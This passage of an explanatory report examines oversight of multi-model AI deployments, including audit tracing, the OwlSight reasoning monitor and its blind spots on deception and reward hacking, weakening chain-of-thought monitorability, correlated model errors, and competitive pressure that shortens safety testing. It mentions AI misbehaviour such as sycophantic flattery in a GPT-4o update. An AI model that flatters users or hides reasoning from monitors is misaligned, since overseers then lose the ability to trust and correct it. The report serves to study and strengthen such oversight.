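An investigator can then follow the claim from the invoice to the payment, even though models from four developers handled it or could have. The format has recently become better suited to agents. Older tracing had spans for web requests and database queries but none for starting an agent, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that builds on this format. The paper's example is a loan-approval assistant, which, like the insurer's system, makes decisions about people's money. When the assistant starts, its software registers it as high-risk. Before each request reaches the model, one check blocks attempts to manipulate the assistant and another replaces personal details with markers such as "[REDACTED_EMAIL]". The product then records which model answered, how long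 it took and how many tokens it used. It also computes a hash of the input and the output, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so an auditor can detect later editing. Finally, a human reviewer's decision is added to the record, and the company can export everything as one file.

Traccia also looks for model calls that ran without any safety check, which would be especially useful in a multi-model deployment. If an engineer added D and forgot to put the output filter on its route, the trace would show the gap the first time D ran rather than after a bad decision.

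The paper shows that such a record is possible but doesn't measure how many violations Traccia detects or how often it raises false alarms. Most of its authors work at the company Algen.AI, and their comparison with eight other products presents Traccia as the only one that turns such records into evidence for regulators. They acknowledge that Traccia mostly works in an "observe and alert" mode, and they leave blocking an agent's operations to future versions. The insurer's payment software would still have to enforce the payment limit.

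### What the record leaves out

The most important thing missing from the records is often the text of the prompts and answers. Greptime notes that OpenTelemetry's software for OpenAI's models records this text only if someone turns this on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the format, requires software that records text to let users turn this off, partly because people may type in sensitive information. A home insurance claim, for example, can include a policyholder's medical details. Without the text, however, an investigator may learn that B read 6,000 tokens at 10:04 but not what was in them. The insurer could keep the full text of refused and disputed claims under tight access rules, and redacted text for the rest.

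The record also can't contain reasoning that a developer withholds, and it doesn't prove which model answered. In Naik and colleagues' example, the request goes to the gateway OpenRouter through software made for OpenAI's interface. The resulting span has "openai" in its name, and only a separate field identifies the model. That field is accurate only if the host reports the model correctly.

A common format doesn't guarantee common field names, either. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development". Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing recording software keeps producing the older version by default, so two teams in one company may store the same fact under different names. Additions for particular developers, such as OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client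 operations*, extend the shared rules and sometimes override them. Greptime calls the software for OpenAI the most mature, while community libraries cover Anthropic and others. An insurer that searches its logs for one field name could therefore find all of B's calls and none of D's. It can avoid this by having the gateway translate all records into a single list of fields.

Finally, Traccia deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, though it keeps human approvals separately. If a policyholder complained after the traces were deleted, the insurer could prove who approved the refusal but not what input the model had received.

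### OwlSight's test on unfamiliar models

If its records were all in one format, the insurer could use a single monitor to read the reasoning of all its models. In October 2026, Yan and colleagues, most of them at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested whether a monitor trained on some developers' models works on models from other developers.

OwlSight is a small language model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, that checks a model's reasoning for one behaviour at a time. The user describes the behaviour in words, including what does and doesn't count as doing it. The description can be specific ("did the model leak this email password?") or broad ("did the model leak private information?"). OwlSight takes the task, the reasoning and the description as input, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the behaviour shaped the reasoning. It is never given the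 final answer or tool results.

Yan and colleagues trained OwlSight on 17,812 questions about 8,796 pieces of reasoning. The questions covered eleven kinds of behaviour, including deception, privacy leaks and reward hacking. All the reasoning came from DeepSeek's models. A DeepSeek model also produced many of the labels, so OwlSight may have learned some of that model's blind spots.

The measure multiplies the share the monitor flags among cases with the behaviour by the share it passes among cases without it. A monitor that flags 90% of cases with the behaviour and passes 99% of those without it scores 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89 out of 100. A monitor that never flags anything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 25.

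The transfer test used reasoning from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, neither of which appeared in training. The table gives the scores for specific descriptions. The comparison scores are from the better of two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, given the same descriptions.

| Behaviour | OwlSight, main test | OwlSight on Kimi | Better general model on Kimi | OwlSight on GLM | Better general model on GLM |
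|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a particular method of reasoning | 65.5 | 62.9 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 48.8 |
| Using a particular skill | 75.9 | 82.1 | 17.7 | 76.0 | 22.0 |
| Giving in to pressure to agree | 78.5 | 86.1 | 77.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Following all instructions | 38.8 | 38.1 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 35.8 |

OwlSight transferred well on the first three behaviours, with scores close to those in the main test, where most of the reasoning came from DeepSeek's models. When broad descriptions were also counted, it beat both general models in 13 of 16 comparisons. This is encouraging for a company that wants one monitor for several developers' models.

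The exception is instruction following on GLM. OwlSight had to predict from the reasoning alone whether the final answer would obey every instruction, which is hard for any monitor. For rules like this, the insurer would do better to check the output. If B must refer every claim above $10,000 to an adjuster, a line of ordinary code can find the claims B didn't refer.

More importantly, the transfer test covered only four of the eleven behaviours. It left out deception, sabotage, privacy leaks and reward hacking, which are the most important for a monitor to catch. OwlSight was weak on two of these even in the main test. With specific descriptions, it scored 18 on reward hacking, compared with 41 for the general model Qwen3.8-Flash, and 49 on deception, compared with 65 for Grok 4.6. The transfer test included neither of these models, so OwlSight's success there is less impressive than it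 looks.

The average scores in the main test suggest that a trained monitor is most useful when descriptions are broad. With broad descriptions, OwlSight averaged 66.8 and the best general model 55.1. With specific descriptions, the averages were 69.6 and 68.3. OwlSight also had help that the general models lacked, because Yan and colleagues had chosen an alarm threshold for it using separate data. An insurer that can say exactly what it is worried about may therefore do nearly as well with a general model and a carefully written description. OwlSight would still probably be cheaper to run, because it is small.

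A monitor's average score can also hide how well it detects particular behaviours. When Yan and colleagues rebuilt OwlSight on a smaller Llama model with the same training data, its average fell to 62.5 and its score for detecting the use of a skill fell from 76 to 50, but its score for detecting deception rose from 49 to 63. A company worried mainly about deception would prefer this version despite its lower average.

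OwlSight needs to read a model's reasoning, so it doesn't work with models whose developers return none. Summaries are an intermediate case. When Yan and colleagues shortened the reasoning but kept its main logical steps, the averages fell to 65.5 for specific descriptions and 60.8 for broad ones. This suggests that a good summary would keep most of the useful evidence. A developer's summary might leave out more, since it may be written to inform users rather than to help a monitor.

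### Why one alarm threshold does not suit every model

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. OwlSight used one threshold throughout. Yan and colleagues chose it using separate data pooled from all eleven behaviours and didn't adjust it for Kimi or GLM.

A monitor can rank cases almost perfectly and still need different thresholds for different types of behaviour. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues had OwlSight score the same piece of reasoning twice, once for a behaviour it contained and once for a behaviour it didn't. The average scores were 1.00 and 0.83 for sabotage, and 0.68 and 0.06 for methods of reasoning. OwlSight gave the behaviour that was present the higher score in 99% of the sabotage pairs and 94% of the others. But with a threshold of 0.5, the average score for an absent sabotage behaviour would raise a false alarm,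 while with a threshold of 0.9, the average score for a method of reasoning that was present would not raise an alarm.

Replacing the model that a monitor watches could shift the scores in the same way. If D writes more hesitantly than B, a monitor that has learned to treat hesitation as suspicious will give higher scores to all of D's work, good and bad.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose B and D each handle 100,000 runs, of which 100 are bad, and the insurer uses the threshold it chose for B on both. The monitor catches 90% of B's bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. For D, the figures are 60% and 5%.

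| | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs caught | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 999 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Hours to check all alarms, at 15 minutes each | 272 | 1,264 |

The monitor catches a third fewer of D's bad runs and creates almost five times as much work. Staff who find one real problem in every 84 alarms may also start to dismiss alarms without looking, and could then miss some of the 60 bad runs the monitor does catch.

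The insurer might not notice, because D normally handles few claims. If D does 5% of the work, the overall false alarm rate is only 1.2%. But in the earlier traffic calculation, D caused about four fifths of the failures. With these catch rates, the monitor would catch about 66% of the whole system's failures, compared with 90% when the insurer tested it on B.

The insurer can't work out the workload from the measure used for OwlSight either. In this example, a monitor that catches 70% of bad runs and passes 99% of good ones scores about 69, close to OwlSight's average, and produces 999 false alarms. A monitor that catches 83.5% of bad runs and passes 83.5% of good ones scores about 70 but produces roughly 16,500. The insurer should therefore ask for the two rates separately.

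To set a threshold for D, staff can run the monitor on 1,000 of D's ordinary decisions that adjusters have confirmed are good. They then set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so that 1% of these decisions raise an alarm. With a sample of this size, the actual rate of false alarms will probably be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

The catch rate is harder to measure because bad runs are rare. If one run in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one, so staff have to plant errors. If the monitor catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. Real errors may be different, and a forgery that adjusters wrote in an afternoon is likely to be easier to spot than a practised fraudster's.

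Raising D's threshold until only 1% of good runs cause an alarm may not be enough, because it would also reduce the number of bad runs caught, possibly to well below 60. If that is too few, the insurer needs a better monitor or more evidence about D's work. If it can get neither, it should give D less authority.

### The trend in monitorability

Even a well-calibrated monitor may become less effective with the next generation of models. AISI tests models before release to track the properties that make them monitorable. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reported similar declines in recent models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their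 reasoning text as they become more intelligent. It based this on two indirect measures that it calls imperfect, so the direction of the change is more certain than its speed.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or that takes a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and it warned in May that oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. It makes sense for a deployer to keep its monitors, test them again with every new model, and make sure that permissions and spending limits would contain the damage if a monitor missed something.

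Common measurements would help buyers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that data on monitors' performance could show how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, calls for research on monitorability and for standards in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). In September, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed that developers work with outside evaluators on verified reports of how much step-by-step work their models can do without writing readable text. The evaluators could rely on interviews with employees and wouldn't need to see the models' designs. If developers agreed, the insurer could compare suppliers on this before buying.

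Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. A company can already sometimes replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, getting similar ability and better monitorability for a higher computing bill. Monitoring also improved when a weak monitor reasoned for longer, and when the monitor saw the agent's answers to follow-up questions. The insurer could use follow-up questions for large claims, where a few extra cents hardly matter.

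Training can also make models easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their own answers. This improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had earlier become harder to monitor, without training them against a monitor. The insurer could try this on its downloaded copy of A, provided it retested A's refusals afterwards. Only the developers can do this for B, C and D.

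## Whether models from different developers fail independently

A monitor that is accurate on average can still miss most of the mistakes made by the model it checks if the same cases are difficult for both models. The insurer hopes to avoid this by buying B and C from different developers.

Companies use models from several developers for three purposes, and each needs a different kind of independence. D protects the insurer against an outage at B if the two run on separate services, even if they would make identical mistakes. C catches B's mistakes only if the two tend to get different claims wrong, but both can run in the same data centre. Society gains only if different companies make different mistakes. If every home insurer bought the same four models, each would have a varied system, yet all might refuse to cover the same unusual house.

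### The joint-failure formula

If two models have failure rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail on the same case is

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the rate at which both models would fail together if their failures were unrelated. The correlation r measures how much their failures tend to coincide. When r is 0, they coincide only by chance, and when r is 1, the two models fail on exactly the same cases.

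Suppose that B and C would each decide 5% of claims wrongly if they worked separately.

| r | Claims that both get wrong | Share of B's mistakes that C catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

At r = 0.5, C catches fewer than half of B's mistakes, although 95% of C's decisions are right. Even at r = 0.1, B and C fail together nearly three times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

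The insurer could reduce joint failures by choosing a reviewer whose errors are less correlated with B's or one that is more accurate. Lowering r from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts joint failures from 2.6% to 1.7%. Keeping r at 0.5 but replacing C with a model that errs on 2% of claims cuts them to 1.6%.

Some designs leave r out. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes making AI systems reliable through consensus among several runs, and assumes that runs with different random seeds make independent errors. On that assumption, five runs that each fail 5% of the time would all fail about once in 3.2 million cases.

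### Outages and shared services

The formula also works for outages. The earlier estimate that B and D would both be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, assumed an r of 0. An r of 0.3 raises that to about 27 hours.

Two developers may rent computers from the same cloud company, and the insurer's gateway serves both of their models. A Copilot customer gets GPT and Claude through one Microsoft service, so a fault there could remove both. Customers can also spread an outage. If thousands of companies switch from B to D at once, D may start rejecting requests. The insurer should ask each host which cloud and region it uses, and check its gateway logs for times when both models failed.

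An outage can also cause a wrong answer. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a system in which Gemini and Qwen models extracted hazard codes for chemicals and then voted. Voting corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single model. In the remaining case, a server error removed one Gemini vote, and one of the two remaining models had left out a code. The insurer can guard against this by having the payment software hold a claim whenever C's review is missing.

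### The two 2025 studies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets. The first contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and the second contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. The third contains 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

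When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time on HELM, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, against 13% by chance.

These percentages differ from r, which depends on whether two models fail on the same questions, not on what they answer. Two models could fail on all the same questions, with an r of 1, and never give the same wrong answer. This matters to the insurer because a mismatch alerts an adjuster, as when B proposes $14,000 for a claim worth $4,000 and C separately calculates $9,000. With an r of 0.5 and 60% agreement on wrong answers, errors in about 1.6% of claims would go unnoticed. If the only choices are to pay or refuse, two wrong models always agree, so errors would go unnoticed in the full 2.6% of claims that both get wrong.

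Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they had different developers and architectures. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and other features, sharing a developer added only about 7 percentage points of agreement on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on HELM. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

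Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with another measure:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. The measure also uses the probability a model gives to each possible answer, so two models that narrowly disagree still count as similar. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its band. They found that models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes, and they warn that a jury of models could therefore amplify its members' shared errors.

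#### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Two unrelated models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

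The new method infers a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this weakness by analysing only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common but seemed uncorrelated. The correlation appeared once they added other developers' models. They conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right.

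A wrong payment costs the insurer the same whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If B and C both fail because a photograph is blurred, a model from a fifth developer will probably fail too, but an adjuster who calls the plumber may not.

### Tests on newer models and agents

Later studies find the same pattern outside multiple-choice tests. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws. The best agent, running on xAI's Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws. Together with OpenAI's GPT-6 sol and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, it found 89.8%.

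All three agents in the trio missed the same 27 flaws. With the same success rates but independent failures, they would have all missed only three or four. All eight agents missed 23 flaws, compared with fewer than one expected if they failed independently. Yang and colleagues can't say whether the excess comes from difficult flaws, strict grading, errors by the AI judge or shared training data.

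The trio still found 31 more flaws than Grok alone, which favours mixing developers. But each agent had only one attempt at each change, so nobody knows how many flaws Grok would have found in three attempts. With the trio, someone would also have to read about ten findings per change instead of three.

With more than two models, r is not enough to calculate how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all cases, and every pair has an r of 0. All three could fail together on 25% of cases or never, depending on how their failures overlap. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

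The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. Chen found that when 79 science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model failed on the same 10. When there are options, at least one model in a large group is likely to guess correctly. The insurer should therefore expect more joint failures when its models calculate an amount than when they choose between paying and refusing.

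### Why the errors overlap

Developers collect much of the same public text. If C also trained on B's answers, it may have learned B's misreadings. Training methods are also similar. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes converged more strongly in models trained to follow instructions, and that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more varied. None of these studies establishes how much each cause contributes.

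Unclear instructions can cause models to make the same mistake even if they have nothing else in common. In a 1986 experiment, 27 people separately wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. In a million tests of 48 programs, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. If the insurer's prompt doesn't explain whether "flood" includes a burst pipe, B and C may guess wrong in the same way, and a clearer prompt would help more than adding a model from another developer.

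Shared inputs have the same effect, as when a mistake in A's record misleads both B and C.

### Whether mixing developers still helps

Overlapping errors make a second model less useful, but it still helps. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. About two thirds of the groups never failed. The programs in a group could differ in model, harness or programming language, so the result is stronger evidence for variety in general than for using models from different developers.

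*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the use of a second developer's model more directly. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and scripts and plant 150 errors in them. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Of the 145 errors available for that comparison, they found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The mixed pair may therefore have beaten two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, not because it comes from a different developer. Reviews by a cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, were no better than Claude's. Song also couldn't check Claude's reviews against its original output, and nobody audited the program that matched findings to errors.

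Mixing models can reduce accuracy when one is much better than the others. In Chen's tests, a majority vote among three models was on average less accurate than the best of the three, by 10 percentage points on hard questions, because the weaker models outvoted it. When models were similarly accurate, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points on one test.

Panels of judges show the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

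k / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Nine judges with an average correlation (r) of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same r could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one set of questions and beat it on two others, by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Earlier research had favoured panels, but Kohli notes that it compared them with the average judge. A company that can't tell in advance which judge is best may still be better off with a panel.

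Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that choosing models by developer is a weak strategy. They tested 15 downloadable models, using probes that read each model's internal activity to see whether it accepted a false statement. Pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

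People may differ from models more than models differ from each other. *PROBE* (2026) found that leading coding agents report similar types of bugs, which are quite different from the bugs human maintainers fix. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) likewise found that human and AI reviewers complement each other. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. An adjuster who checks a sample of the claims B and C agree on is therefore likely to catch mistakes that another model would miss.

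### Risk across society

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms each chose a quarter at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If they all used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. With 20 models spread across the firms, about 20% got none, far fewer than with one model but far more than if the firms had decided independently. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable.

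It isn't clear that this makes applicants worse off overall. In another of their simulations, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all the firms shared a model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared algorithm raises the risk of the same people being rejected everywhere. But *Monocultural Biases* (2026) points out that racial discrimination by human employers varies greatly from firm to firm, so an applicant whom one firm treats unfairly may do better at another. If the firms used models with the same bias, that applicant could be treated unfairly by all of them.

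In finance, shared models may already be affecting a whole market. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research in which trading in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, as it would if investors relied on the same models. The insurer can't measure this kind of risk from its own records, but a regulator could by comparing several insurers' decisions on the same applications.

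### Measuring joint failure on the insurer's own claims

The insurer can test whether C catches B's mistakes. Because serious errors are rare, staff should start by collecting about 100 claims that B decided wrongly, drawn from rechecked cases, adjusters' corrections and complaints. They should then have C decide each claim without seeing B's proposal.

Suppose that C gets 40 of the 100 wrong, so its catch rate is about 60%. If B errs on 1% of all claims and C on 5%, the joint failure rate is 0.4%, eight times the rate expected if their errors were independent. But the formula gives an r of only 0.16, which seems harmless. When failures are rare, the catch rate is a better guide than r.

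Staff should then repeat the test with C reviewing B's proposals, as it does in normal use. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output than when both judge the same claims separately. If C catches 60% of B's mistakes when it decides for itself but only 40% as a reviewer, the insurer should have C decide before it sees B's proposal and then compare the two answers.

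For larger groups, Chen suggests counting the cases that every model gets wrong. If B, C and D all fail on the same 20 of 1,000 claims and the best of them fails on 30, no router or vote that picks one of their answers can beat the best model's accuracy by more than one percentage point. The insurer would learn this before paying for a router.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Staff ask each model, in separate requests, whether the leak began before the policy started and whether it began on or after that day. Only one answer can be yes, so if both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept only the false statement, so the number of shared errors it finds is a minimum. In tests on models' answers, after correction for a tendency to say yes, it found between 30%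 and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors again whenever a model changes. A reviewer that the insurer chose for its differences from the old B may make many of the same mistakes as the new B.

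## How competition leads to rushed integration and weak validation

Remeasuring a reviewer's errors, rerunning past claims and recalibrating monitors after every model change takes time that a company under pressure from competitors may decide it can't spare. The argument that competition reduces testing is plausible, but proof is scarce because companies rarely publish how they tested a system and almost never publish which tests they skipped.

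### Two races

Developers compete to release models, and deployers compete to put them to use. A developer that expects a rival's launch next month can launch sooner by giving testers less time, testing an earlier version than the one it will sell, or releasing the model before its misuse filters are ready. Any flaw that remains then reaches thousands of customers at once.

Deployers take different shortcuts from developers. If another insurer starts advertising same-day decisions, the home insurer might shorten its parallel trial, use the new model with prompts written for the old one, or give it access to payments before anyone has set a spending limit. These shortcuts affect fewer people than a developer's mistake, but nobody else is likely to correct them because only the insurer knows what it skipped.

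The two races make each other worse. If each of the insurer's four developers released a new version every three months and the insurer adopted them all, it would replace 16 models a year. Fully validating them, at the 655 hours per model estimated earlier, would take about 10,500 hours, or the work of five or six full-time employees, though reusing checked claims would lower the total. The insurer could skip some versions, but not indefinitely, because developers retire their old models. In turn, deployers that always buy the current leader reward whichever developer releases first.

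### A game between two firms

Suppose two competing firms each decide whether to validate a new system properly or rush it into use. The table shows each firm's payoff, with the row firm's first.

| | Rival validates | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm validates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A firm scores one point more by rushing, whatever its rival does. If the rival validates, the firm scores 4 instead of 3, and if the rival rushes, it scores 2 instead of 1. Both firms therefore rush and score 2 each, although they would both prefer the 3 they would get if both validated.

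If rushing carries an expected penalty c (the chance of paying a penalty multiplied by its size), it brings 4 − c against a rival that validates and 2 − c against one that rushes. Once c is greater than 1, validating is better in both cases. If one point is worth $10 million, a $50 million penalty is large enough only if the chance of paying it is above 20%.

The penalty has to apply to both firms. If only one faces an expected penalty of 1.5, it validates and gets 1, while its rival rushes and gets 4. A company that promises on its own to test thoroughly puts itself in the same position.

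The game assumes that the firms are identical, choose once and can't see each other's choice. It treats validation as all or nothing, when in practice a firm can do part of it. It also assumes that rushing wins business, which isn't true if the system breaks down in its first week. Most importantly, the payoffs include only what the firms gain or lose. If an insurer refuses a policyholder's valid claim, the refusal affects the payoffs only if it also harms the insurer.

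The prospects for validation are better if firms choose more than once, as real firms do with every release. Each firm could validate until the other rushes, then rush in every later round. If a firm values each round at d times the one before, validating is worth 3 / (1 − d) in total and rushing is worth 4 + 2d / (1 − d), so validating is at least as good when d is ½ or more. But this works only if each firm can tell whether the other has rushed, and test records, unlike release dates, usually aren't public.

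*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. More teams and more hostility between them increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Surprisingly, so does more information about how capable each team is. Public rankings of models supply this kind of information, whereas the repeated game requires information about testing.

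*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the idea to companies. It argues that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that markets, liability and regulation encourage them to invest more but may not do so strongly enough. It also lists conditions that make cooperation easier, most of which correspond to changes in the table: a higher reward when both firms validate, a smaller loss for validating alone, a smaller gain from rushing alone, and a worse result when both rush. The remaining condition is trust. If the gain from rushing alone fell from 4 to 2.5, a firm would do best by copying its rival, so it should validate if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

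### What developers have done

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, when they had previously had several months. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, and one of them recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

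Both accounts could be true. Suppose that testers working at the old pace need two months on average to find a particular dangerous ability, and that they are equally likely to find it on any day. They would have about a 95% chance of finding it within six months but only 11% within a week. If automation made them ten times as fast, their chance of finding it within a week would rise to 69%. To match the six-month test in a week, they would have to work about 26 times as fast. That speedup is believable for a test that a computer can run overnight, but less so for discovering a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

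In the clearest public case of weak validation from that spring, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. The case has no proven connection with competition. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good, and that it released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its release process had no specific test for flattery. A few more weeks of the same tests would probably not have helped, but taking the testers' doubts seriously would have delayed the release only briefly.

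Companies' written policies are better evidence of competitive pressure than release dates. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change publicly, judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

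In the game, this clause is a reply to a rival that has already rushed. Its last condition limits the damage, because two developers who both followed it would each have to remain more careful than the other, so they couldn't keep undercutting each other. A single reckless developer could still lower the standard for every developer with such a clause. The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has tested any model less.

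Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions committed the company to hold back a model until the safeguards its abilities required were ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published goals and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself unilaterally if competitors were "blazing ahead", which is the position of the firm that validates alone and gets a payoff of 1.

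A senior executive cited competition as the reason for dropping the promise to pause, which is unusually direct evidence that competition affects a developer's rules. But dropping that promise is different from cutting tests, and customers could learn more from regular risk reports than they did from the promise. Developers revise these policies often, so a customer should read the version in force when it signs a contract.

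On 18 November 2026, Google launched its fourth model in seven weeks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) covered the launch in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. This pace alone doesn't show that Google tested the models poorly. A developer can test several models at once, so each of the four could have had three months of testing. To show that the testing was weak, an outsider would need to know how long it lasted, whether Google tested the same version that it sold, and which problems it left unfixed.

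The effect on deployers is easier to establish. An insurer that began the nine-week validation procedure on the day of the first release would not have finished it before the fourth release.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The best-documented case of a large deployer changing models under pressure is that of the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Court records contain more detail about its decisions than a private company would normally publish.

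#### Four suppliers, one model

In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to help it build AI agents for national security work. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that each company received a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon chose xAI even though an update had recently caused the company's chatbot, Grok, to produce racist and antisemitic comments.

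The Pentagon had contracts with four suppliers but did not have four working models. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's Claude, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Another supplier's model can serve as a fallback only after someone has connected it to the department's systems and validated it there.

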